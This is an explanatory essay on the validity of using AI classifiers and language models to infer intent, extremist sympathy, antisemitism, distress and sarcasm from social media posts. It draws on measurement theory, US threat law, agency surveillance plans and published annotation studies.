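# The Validity of Inferring Intent, Ideology and Emotion from People's Posts with AI

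## What these systems claim to infer, and what would make the inference valid

Governments, companies and schools use artificial intelligence to read what people write online and judge whether the writers mean harm, support an extremist organisation or are close to breaking down. The software may be a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can label a post by following written instructions. Psychologists face the same difficulty of inferring what is in someone's mind when they use personality tests, and they have a vocabulary for asking when such an inference is justified.

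Take an invented case. A banned group has recently set fire to a bus depot, and someone posts this:

> Three nights without sleep. I finally get why they burned the depot. After tomorrow none of this is my problem.

One system could label this author as planning an attack, since the post mentions both arson and a deadline. Software for finding supporters of banned groups could label them a sympathiser because of the words "I finally get why". A tool for detecting distress could pick out the sleepless nights and treat the last sentence as a hint of suicide. The post is equally consistent with a history student who has stayed up to finish an essay, due tomorrow, on a 1911 strike in which the strikers burned a tram depot.

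Organisations want to infer intent, ideology and emotion from people's posts. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) quoted a procurement document from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The agency asked contractors to search social media for signs of a "proclivity for violence" and of "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies", and to keep a running count of negative references to the agency. Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, relayed a report of a US plan to check visa applicants' posts. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that monitor pupils online for schools. According to the companies' websites, ten use AI to flag activity, twelve monitor pupils around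 the clock and outside school, and only six have people who review the flags.

### From a post to an action

Five steps lie between the post and whatever happens to its author.

1. Someone defines the target. "Sympathy" could mean agreement with the group's aims, approval of the fire, or a wish to join.
2. A model or a person reads the post and settles what it states: who "they" are, what "get why" means, what ends tomorrow.
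3. The system attributes a state to the author. A post can express understanding for arsonists without its author approving of arson, so this step needs support of its own.
4. The system produces a flag, an output that singles out the post or the person for review or action.
5. Somebody acts on the flag. A counsellor telephones, a platform closes the account, or the police visit.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after automated systems flag a conversation with ChatGPT. These conversations are private messages to a machine rather than posts, but they raise the same question. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. The company may then ban the user, notify the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, or alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated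 systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can help interpret a conversation, but even careful review cannot make the inference valid if nobody defined at the start what the system was meant to detect.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Intent, sympathy and distress are constructs, which nobody can observe directly and which have to be measured through signs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of this idea and includes "latent hostility" among its examples. Some tests don't need a construct, because an employer who uses a wooden-block test to find out which applicants will work well can later compare the scores with their work. But there is no outcome that everyone would accept as hostility itself, so the investigator has to build a case from many partial signs.

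"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore checks whether scores rise with friends' ratings of tenseness, whether anxious patients score higher than other groups, and whether scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, as they should be if ambition is not the explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct.

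Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. He extended this principle to any way of observing behaviour, which includes reading posts. A distress score might justify showing someone a helpline number but not sending a police officer, so each use needs its own validity argument. Messick also described two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow, which he called construct underrepresentation. For example, a distress detector that responds only to sad words will miss people who joke about their despair. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as when a hostility score rises with slang, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

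Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, whether or not they are right. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) puts reliability first, because one should know that a procedure measures something before asking what it measures. An LLM can be almost perfectly reliable and still not measure what it is meant to. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model score 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Over five runs the scores agreed almost exactly, with coefficients above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same respondents had answered survey questions on these three subjects, and the model's scores correlated with their answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10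 for explainability.

Much of that gap may exist because the model and the survey measured different things under the same name. The model rated how prominent concern was in a text, while the survey asked how strongly the respondent felt it, and business associations sounded more worried in public than in their survey answers. Many of these writers were institutions addressing a regulator, so the figures do not carry over to private people's posts. They do show that near-perfect reliability is compatible with almost any degree of validity.

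Pita (2026) argues in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* that agreement between a model and human readers is also a form of reliability. He describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from speed-dating transcripts how attracted the daters were. The model's and the raters' judgments correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with whether the pair exchanged contact details at only about 0.12. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This is a single study of an outcome that is hard to predict, but anyone who checked the model only against the raters would miss a shared mistake like this.

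### Whose labels, and what the scores count

The value of a check therefore depends on whose labels the developer uses. A third-party label comes from a human or machine reader who has only the post to go on, while a first-party label comes from the author and describes their own state or view. Three annotators might all label the depot post "sympathises with the group" when the student would have labelled it "tired".

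An author's own account of a post can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the criterion used to validate a test may be no more valid than the test itself, and imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Authors are usually the best witnesses to their own feelings, but their accounts of their intent are less reliable, since a person who plans an attack has every reason to deny it.

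Suppose a school's software reads one post from each of 1,000 pupils, and each pupil tells a researcher in confidence whether they were in distress when they wrote it.

| | Author reports distress | Author reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the post | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Software does not flag it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 of 120, or 0.50. It would fall if fewer than one pupil in ten were in distress. Recall is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55.

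The software and the pupils agree on 900 of the 1,000 posts, but software that flagged nobody would agree with the pupils just as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two labellers with these totals would agree by chance on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804 of the posts. Kappa is the actual gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. For software that flags nobody, kappa is zero.

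Scores computed against third-party labels show only how well the software matches other readers. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who marked the emotions in their own posts, then had strangers and five LLMs label the same posts. Averaged over the emotions, the LLMs reached a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40 against the writers' own labels. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.38, 0.29 and 0.32. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, well behind today's. Whether newer ones would close the gap between their labels and the writers' own depends on what causes it.

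### Posts are not answers to a question

Inferring attributes from posts is difficult partly because posts are by-products of people using a platform. By contrast, the makers of a questionnaire write each item to bring out a particular attribute, every respondent gets the same items, and a skipped item leaves a visible gap. Simons and colleagues point out that we know what a thermometer reading means because somebody built the thermometer to measure temperature, whereas nobody built the hashtag to measure anything. A retweet can mean endorsement or dislike. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a person who never mentions a banned group may detest it, admire it or never have thought about it.

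*ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) is a framework for validating measures that researchers compute from text. It is based on the view that a text has no single meaning, because irony, ambiguity and local references allow different readings. It therefore asks researchers to explain, before measuring a construct, how it should appear in writing. For the depot post, the makers of a sympathy detector would have to explain how sympathisers write about a fire and how their posts differ from those of curious or horrified people.

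Simons and colleagues are fairly hopeful that researchers can use an LLM to ask questions that posts weren't written to answer. They take an established questionnaire, turn "How certain are you...?" into "The author is certain...", put several such items to the model, and check whether its answers are consistent. This supplies the missing question, but the model answers it in place of the post's author, from a text that may have been written to amuse a few friends.

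### Errors that a better model removes, and errors that it does not

A stronger model would fix some mistakes about the depot post and leave others exactly as they were. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, offer a clean way to separate them, although their subject was children's school grades. Let X be everything the system has to go on, Y the truth about the person, and f(X) the system's answer. The average squared error then splits in two:

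E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

Here E[Y|X] is the average true value of Y among people who look the same on X. The last term, learning error, is the distance between the system's answer and that average, and better methods and more training data shrink it. The term before it, irreducible error, is how much the true value of Y varies among people who look the same on X. No method can reduce it, because every method must give those people the same answer.

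If a thousand people wrote the depot post word for word and ten of them planned harm, the best possible system, given only the post, would assign each person a 1 per cent probability of planning harm. That probability would be correct, but it would not help identify the ten.

Learning error can be large. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four LLMs coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. In ten of the nineteen codes, the errors varied with who the speakers were. For low educational ambition, for example, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts to create a pattern that was not in the interviews. A smaller model trained for the task showed such a bias in only one code, so the information was in the transcripts and the LLMs had failed to use it. Misread slang and missed sarcasm are often learning errors too, and better models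 should keep reducing them.

Lundberg and colleagues studied prediction error that no model can remove. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict teenagers' grades at 15 from 12,942 survey answers that families gave up to age 9. The best attempt scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. Interviews with 40 of the families turned up reasons that no algorithm could have known. One girl's father had died after the last survey, and one boy had spent a term doing online school in the basement, where he played video games. Later events can't make a judgement about tonight's distress wrong, but they can affect a judgement about intent, because the person who wrote the post may change his or her mind.

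Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, tried to separate the two kinds for text. They gave LLMs some 10,000 comments by baseball fans and asked them to predict the rating, from 0 to 10, that each fan had given the day out. GPT-4.1 came within one point 67 per cent of the time. A better prompt raised that to 69 per cent, but switching to the newer GPT-5.2 erased the gain. The kind of text mattered far more. Predictions came within one point for 83 to 86 per cent of plainly positive comments, but for only 42 to 44 per cent of comments with complaints, where fans might criticise the queues and parking and still give the day a nine.

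The researchers, who work for a text-analysis company, attribute part of the shortfall to the models' tendency to score comments too low when they contain negative words, which prompts can correct. They attribute the rest to how much weight fans gave their own complaints, which the comments do not show. They acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate the two explanations, and they compared only three models, all from one company. But a newer model did no better, as one would expect if much of the missing information was never in the text.

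*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) stresses, however, that "irreducible" is relative to the models and information at hand, and that new data or a reframed target can move the limit. The student's previous ten posts might settle the question about the depot, and so might a friend who asks "are you all right?". For an agency that screens posts, gathering new data means collecting more about all thousand authors to find the ten.

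More data does not help when the construct being inferred is undefined. If "sympathy" may mean either understanding or approval, there is nothing to check the system's answer against, and two agencies can reach opposite verdicts on the depot post even if both read it correctly. A model that receives only the name of a construct fills in whatever it associates with that name, which Pita calls definitional opacity. The wording of the prompt can then determine the result. In one study that he cites, an LLM marked texts as appealing to authority 96 per cent more often than human coders did, and 38 per cent less often after researchers added worked examples to the prompt. A stronger model might be more consistent, but it would still be applying a meaning that nobody had chosen. The people who commission the system have to choose the meaning and write down which components must be present and what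 would count against each.

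## Turning intent, sympathy and extremism into labels

Agencies usually start with a phrase from a law, an order or a contract, which somebody then has to turn into a label that a model can output. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to do this with some very broad phrases in its Extreme Vetting Initiative, which was meant to automate the tracking and assessment of foreigners in the United States. The Intercept (2017) reported that ICE wanted software to evaluate an applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society". In a letter published by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, opponents of the plan quoted another aim, to "assess whether an applicant intends to commit criminal or terrorist acts".

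Fifty-four experts in machine learning and related fields wrote to the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, that no computational method could measure these traits reliably. Nobody had defined the traits, so developers would have to use proxies that were easier to observe. The experts suggested that software might treat a Facebook post criticising US foreign policy as a sign of a threat to the national interest, or a high income as a sign of contributing to society. In May 2018, according to the Washington Post, ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement because no ready-made software could do what it wanted, and decided to pay for human analysts instead.

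Today's LLMs will output a score for "positively contributing member of society" if asked, so the practical obstacle that stopped ICE is gone. The experts' objection still applies because the phrase remains undefined.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that developers have to state and test the assumption that links each observable sign to the construct, which ICE had not done. Some US health systems, for example, wanted to offer extra care to the patients who would benefit most. Developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and that high costs showed great need. But people who struggle to see a doctor cost less than equally sick people who see one easily, and only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black.

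Jacobs and Wallach argue that a measure should draw on "those—and only those" properties that belong to the construct. The cost measure did not meet this standard because it left out untreated illness and also reflected access to doctors. Messick calls these two faults underrepresentation and irrelevant variance, and a label for posts can have either or both.

### Intent

American criminal law grades intent by what a person thinks about the result of an act. People act with purpose when they want the result, with knowledge when they are practically certain that it will follow, and recklessly when they are aware of a substantial risk and carry on regardless. Suppose the manager of the bus depot finds this comment under a photograph of herself:

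> I know which bus you take home.

A model that sees only a comment has to give it the same label whatever the person who posted it intended. A sacked driver may post a comment to frighten the woman who reads it. An amateur songwriter may post the same words as a line from his new song, quite sure that they will frighten her, although that isn't his purpose. Somebody else may suspect that she will take them badly and post them anyway. A passenger who rides the same bus every evening may just be trying to be friendly.

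The US Supreme Court has twice ruled on how much the author's state of mind matters in prosecutions for threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), it overturned the conviction of a man who had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that others would take the posts as threats. The Court held that a conviction under the federal threat statute also depended on the defendant's own state of mind. It would be enough that he meant the posts as threats or knew they would be taken that way, but the Court left open whether recklessness would be enough.

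In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment requires states to consider a speaker's state of mind before punishing threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado's courts had asked only how a reasonable person would see the messages. Justice Kagan's majority opinion required the state to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the messages as threatening violence. The Court wanted to protect lawful speech, because people who are unsure what counts as a threat tend to avoid saying things that are legal. The standard for incitement is higher and requires that the speaker intend the disorder.

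Annotators can label a comment "threatening" by judging how an ordinary reader would take it, which is the test the Colorado courts applied. A model can learn to match those labels, but since *Counterman* that judgement alone cannot support a conviction. Much of the evidence about Counterman's awareness was not in the messages themselves. "Good morning sweetheart" seems harmless unless the reader knows that the recipient had repeatedly blocked him.

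Annotators also interpret posts according to how they use language themselves. Justice Sotomayor warned in a concurring opinion that outsiders can misread how members of religious and cultural minorities talk. A model trained on outsiders' labels will repeat their misreadings.

Threat law also concerns something different from what ICE wanted to know, because the speaker's state of mind matters there only as it relates to how others will take the words. A person can be guilty of threatening to burn down the depot without planning to do it, and someone who is planning to burn it down but never mentions it has not made a threat. Posts that led to convictions for threats would therefore be poor training data for a label like "intends to commit terrorist acts". The people who write the labels need separate ones for how the comment reads, whether the author understood how others would take it,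 and whether the author planned any harm, each with the option "cannot tell from the post".

### Sympathy

"Sympathy" with a violent group covers at least four things an author may be doing. These invented posts are all about the depot fire.

| What the author does | Sample post |
|---|---|
| Understands the cause | "They cut the night buses and sacked forty drivers. Of course somebody snapped." |
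| Shares the group's aims | "The group is right about the night buses. Whoever lit that fire set us back ten years." |
| Approves of the violence | "Best thing that ever happened to that depot." |
| Materially supports the group | "£340 for the lads so far. Same account as last month if you want to chip in." |

These don't form a scale from 1 to 4 that a model could output as a sympathy score, because a person can enjoy the fire without ever having thought about night buses, or share every aim and still detest it. Jacobs and Wallach would call using such a score a failure of structural validity, meaning that the measure assumes relations among the parts of a construct that do not hold.

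Material support also differs in kind because it is an act. The post is only a lead, while a bank record could show whether anyone paid, and whether the money went to the group or to a lawyer for one of its members. The digital-rights group EFF lists material support for terrorism, true threats and incitement to imminent violence among the things the First Amendment does not protect. An author can write any of the first three posts in the table without doing any of these.

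The labels in use don't follow these distinctions. ICE's more recent request for signs of "empathy or affiliation" with violent groups covers every row of the table and more, so a flag could mean anything from pity to membership. The AMCHA Initiative, an American organisation that records antisemitic incidents at universities, has a narrower label, "Condoning Terrorism". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) used AMCHA's records to test LLMs. The label covers "encouraging, justifying, or excusing" the killing or harming of Jews, which excludes people who merely share a group's aims. But it still groups people who urge an attack with people who excuse it afterwards, and a police officer would want to treat the two very differently.

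Halevy and colleagues found that definitions in the prompt helped the models most with categories of rhetoric like sympathy, while worked examples helped more with acts such as assault. Models should therefore be able to separate the four meanings of sympathy when the text makes the difference clear, and the main change needed is to ask for four labels instead of one.

### Hostile attitudes

US agencies use even looser wording for visa holders and applicants. According to EFF, which campaigns against the practice, the Secretary of State told officials to deny student visas to people whose posts show "a hostile attitude toward U.S. citizens or U.S. culture", including government, institutions and founding principles. Other reports describe searches for "pro-Hamas" sentiment and "antisemitic activity". EFF considers these categories vague, and cites the case of a Georgetown University researcher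 whom the government detained over posts that criticised Israel without expressing support for Hamas.

The bracketed list names the things a person might be hostile towards but doesn't define hostility. "Abolish the Senate" is hostile to an institution, yet many patriotic Americans would agree with it. An annotator using this wording would have to decide alone whether contempt, mockery or a wish for reform counts as hostility, and whether one angry post amounts to an attitude.

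### Antisemitism, a construct with rival definitions

People can disagree about what a construct means even after a developer has defined it. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They argue that a developer can still measure such a construct but has to state which understanding the measure uses. They add that disputes between rival definitions are often about values, and that people should conduct them openly as disputes about values, because the affected public can't follow them once they are hidden in the mathematics.

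Antisemitism is a good example because both sides of the dispute over its meaning have published definitions. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its working definition in 2016. It begins with "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (quoted in Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*). Eleven examples follow, seven of them about Israel. Critics of those examples published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", and its guidelines separate speech about Israel that is antisemitic on the face of it from speech that is not. *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* (Dayan, 2026) reviews two further definitions.

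| Invented post | Under the IHRA definition | Under the Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "The Rothschilds run the banks and the banks run us." | Antisemitic, as a myth about Jewish power | Antisemitic, as a coded statement about Jews |
| "Israel is a racist project. Replace it with one state where everybody has an equal vote." | Fits the example about calling the state's existence a racist endeavour | Not antisemitic on its face |
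| "Boycott Israeli fruit. I don't care what other countries get up to." | May fit the example about double standards | Not antisemitic in itself |

Even the IHRA column, with its yes-or-no labels, is more definite than the IHRA's own text. Under that text, the examples "could" be antisemitic "taking into account the overall context", and criticism of Israel like that directed at other countries is not antisemitic.

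Kenneth Stern, the lawyer who drafted the text, also meant it for a different purpose, helping data collectors decide which incidents to put in their reports, according to an article in the journal New Politics. Someone who counts incidents every year with a slightly too broad definition can still see whether the number is rising, but the same definition could wrongly label the one post on which a student's visa depends. Under Messick's principle that each use needs its own validity argument, using the definition in visa decisions needs a separate one.

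No published study appears to have run the same model on the same posts under both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration. Researchers have tended to avoid the disputed cases. Halevy and colleagues kept only categories that both definitions count as antisemitic and dropped records whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) chose the IHRA definition because they considered the Jerusalem Declaration difficult to automate. Many of its distinctions depend on context and the speaker's intent, which text data usually don't reveal. That is a sensible choice for a study, but if every developer reasons this way, the most widely used definition will be the one that is easiest to apply to text without context.

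The nearest evidence comes from Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They gave three current models the same texts under rival published definitions, and also under reworded versions of a single definition to measure the effect of wording alone. For terrorism, changing the definition altered the labels on 22 to 41 per cent of news articles, depending on the model, while rewording altered 11 to 14 per cent. One article reported that gunmen had shot dead a general outside his home. All three models counted this as terrorism under a definition that does not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not under one in which the main victims are generally civilians.

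For hate speech, the rival definitions changed 3 to 5 per cent of labels, but no model labelled more than 3.3 per cent of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so the disagreement was about as large as the category. The terrorism figures may be inflated because the researchers deliberately included borderline articles. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) also found that models gave more inconsistent answers when two definitions differed in their elements, for instance when one covered implicit hate and the other listed exceptions.

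These results are partly good news, since they indicate that models apply the definition in the prompt. They also mean that an agency could change a large share of its "terrorism" labels by switching from one respectable definition to another while using the same model.

The choice of definition also affects how models score, because human annotators apply it when they label the test data. The annotators for *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023), a dataset of tweets, had to name the section of the IHRA definition that a tweet fell under. If they found a tweet antisemitic but no section applied, they had to label it "not antisemitic" and tick a box to record their disagreement. Most of the distortions of the Holocaust that spread during the Covid pandemic fell outside the definition. When Patel and colleagues tested eight open models on a later version of the dataset, a model that labelled such a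 tweet antisemitic would have been marked wrong. The best model reached an F1 of 0.66, which measures agreement with the IHRA definition as these annotators applied it.

Google's Perspective API, an older moderation tool, had both of the faults that Jacobs and Wallach's standard is meant to catch. In *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) ran it on about 57,000 online comments that experts had labelled. Three quarters of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.5 for toxicity, a common threshold, because much antisemitism is politely worded. If used to detect antisemitism, the tool's separate scale for attacks on identity would have measured, in good part, whether a comment mentioned Jews or Israel. Comments that mentioned either but were not antisemitic had a median score of 0.59, while antisemitic comments that mentioned neither had a median of 0.49.

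LLMs are much better than this, but a longer definition does not simply fix their remaining errors, because each added category is one more that an innocent post can resemble. In *You Frame It*, Soemer and Mihaljević (2026) found that giving four LLMs a detailed list of the forms antisemitism takes made them catch more of it but also raise more false alarms.

### The case for a written label

Officials can fairly reply that they have to apply vague standards anyway. A consular officer ordered to refuse people with a hostile attitude must decide what hostility is, with or without software, and backing away from automation in 2018 did not define ICE's phrases. Police officers also needed something practical, which was one reason for the text that became the IHRA definition, according to an account quoted in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019).

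The Algemeiner's opinion piece *Why the Flawed 'Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism' Risks Setting Back Efforts* (2021) uses this as an argument against the rival text. Its author finds it hard to imagine a football stadium's safety officer using the declaration to assess a complaint. The author also objects that the declaration's phrase "Jews as Jews" would not cover the Hungarian government's campaign against the financier George Soros, which never mentioned that he is Jewish. The declaration's guidelines do cover coded speech, but they leave its identification to "context and judgement", so the safety officer would still have to decide what counts as coded.

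If twenty officers each judge hostility by their own unwritten definition, nobody can see where they differ. A written rule can be published, criticised and tested. One way to test it, shown by Mamaev and colleagues, is to run the model under each defensible definition and count the labels that change.

But the argument supports writing the rule down more than it supports giving the rule to a model. An officer who is unsure can ask the applicant what a post meant, whereas a model that must answer yes or no gives an answer for every post, and a fault in its rule affects every account it screens in the same direction. Mamaev and colleagues let their models answer that a text did not contain what the definition required. One model gave that answer for 17 per cent of the articles under one definition of terrorism and for 71 per cent under another. An agency that accepts only yes or no must assign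 all of those cases to one answer or the other, and whoever chooses sets a large part of the standard without writing it down.

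## Reading what a post says

Once an agency has written its definition, a person or a model has to read each post and decide whether it fits. At this step the only question is what a careful reader would take the text to state. Here is another invented post about the fire at the bus depot:

> Best thing that ever happened to that depot, apparently. There was a cleaner inside.

Most people would read this as an attack on those who cheered the fire, although someone cheering could just as well have written its first eight words.

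### Three ways to produce a label

The oldest method is a word list. The software converts the post to lowercase, removes punctuation, and flags the post if enough of its words and phrases match the list. A list meant to catch approval of arson might pair "depot" with "best thing", which would flag this post but miss "that place had it coming". Anyone can check why a list flagged something, but the method ignores how the words around a match change its meaning. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, note that early rule-based systems caught very little of the hate speech in real data.

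To train a classifier, people label thousands of posts, and the training process adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output closely matches their labels. The classifier then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the post if the score passes a threshold. If the training posts included enough sneers of this kind, the classifier could learn that "apparently" often marks somebody else's opinion. It learns a definition only through the labels of people who followed it, so a new definition requires a new round of labelling. Thresholds also differ between tools. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged text at a score of about 0.40 and the tool from Mistral, a French AI company, at about 0.63.

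With an LLM, the developer writes a prompt that contains the definition, the post and the permitted answers, and the model generates one of those answers. Nobody has to label training posts first, and the developer can change the definition quickly. The model can also use the rest of the thread, a photograph or the author's earlier posts if the developer includes them. But, as Pita points out, the model supplies its own meaning for any term that the prompt leaves open. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) asked three LLMs whether YouTube comments contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" without defining any of these terms.

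### How close models come to human readers

Researchers usually compare a model's labels with those of human readers, then check how well the readers agree among themselves. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) did this for the expressed stance of Reddit posts about data centres, meaning the position a reader takes a text to state for or against something. Two people labelled 300 posts under pre-agreed rules and reached a kappa of 0.786 with each other. DeepSeek v3.1, the best of four open models, averaged above 0.6 with them. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) found a similar gap for sentences from news about the war in Ukraine, where two people reached 0.77 with each other, and 0.62 and 0.58 with phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

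But kappa can be high even when the labelling rule is questionable. Koyama and colleagues told their readers and models to label a post "against" if it reported that a data centre had been rejected. Someone who shares the headline "County turns down data centre" therefore counts as an opponent, though a careful reader would find no position in it. When the researchers looked for themes in the 96 posts that the model had labelled favourable, they kept only 12 and dropped the rest because the posts fitted no theme or the label looked wrong.

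On some tasks models already do as well as an individual reader. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) had four graduate students label 40 statements from online discussions of political proposals, such as electing the US president by popular vote, as opposed, neutral or supportive. It then compared each student's label, and GPT-4o's, with the average of the other three students' labels. GPT-4o was closer to that average in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and the other 114 were ties. But all four students gave the same label to only 37.5 per cent of the statements, so an agency that replaced one reader with the model would still get many labels that other readers would dispute.

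Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 LLMs labeled the texts using the same written instructions. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two readers. For yes-or-no labels, they also checked how often the models matched one student's label when the other two students agreed and when they disagreed.

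| | Seven tasks on which people agreed more | Seven tasks on which people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with people, leaving out the oldest model (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matched the third student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models matched the third student when the other two split | 66% | 65% |

The models had trouble with the same texts as the students, and they disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts the students disagreed about. Tossing a coin would match a yes-or-no label half the time, so 65 per cent is a weak result. The students had not trained together or discussed difficult cases, and a practised team would probably have set a higher standard.

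Results depended as much on the task as on the model. People agreed very well on whether a text contained negative campaigning (alpha 0.87), but no better than chance on whether it used emotive rhetoric (−0.02). "Hostile attitude", the phrase US officials apply to visa applicants, seems closer to emotive rhetoric.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two recent models with a human coder in rating AI assistants' answers to political questions on a stance scale. Claude Opus 4.8 came within one point of the coder on 90 per cent of the answers and GPT-5.5 on 79 per cent. Such answers are tidier than most posts. The comparison covered 145 of 700 answers, because the two models had labelled most of the others as refusals.

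### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is hard to identify partly because the author and the reader can disagree about whether it is there. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, distinguish intended sarcasm, which the author means, from perceived sarcasm, which the reader sees. They asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, and to explain the sarcastic one. One user had thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had berated them for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch.

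Oprea and Magdy then had three outsiders label some of the tweets. The outsiders' majority label reached an F1 of 0.616 against the labels the tweets' writers had given. Classifiers that had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets reached at most 0.364 on this one.

Those older datasets were probably too easy. Their makers often counted a tweet as sarcastic if its author had added a tag such as #sarcasm. For one dataset, annotators read the tweets with the tags removed. Of the tagged tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, the annotators had judged 58 per cent not to be sarcastic. Some authors may have added the tag because they expected readers to miss the joke without it. Misreading a joke is understandable when careful readers also miss it, but any conclusions a system then draws about the author will still be wrong.

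LLMs still make many mistakes in detecting sarcasm. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models on two benchmarks that combine words with sound and pictures. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-Omni, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere items) of 0.63 on one and 0.65 on the other. A model about a quarter of its size reached 0.72 and 0.77 after special training, so at least some of Qwen3-Omni's shortfall was learning error. In the results that *Focus on What You Need* (2026) lists for posts with images, the older GPT-4V found 97 per cent of the sarcastic posts, but about four in ten of the posts it called sarcastic were sincere.

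Identifying the type of sarcasm is harder still. *Sarc7* (2025) asked models to choose among seven types, and Gemini 2.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.37.

### Quoted words, slurs and dialect

The post about the cleaner repeats an opinion to condemn it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) calls this mentioning words rather than using them. People who answer hate speech or false claims often have to repeat them, and in casual writing they tend to leave out quotation marks. A system that misses the difference can remove the reply along with the abuse, or instead of it. Teaching models the distinction reduces these errors.

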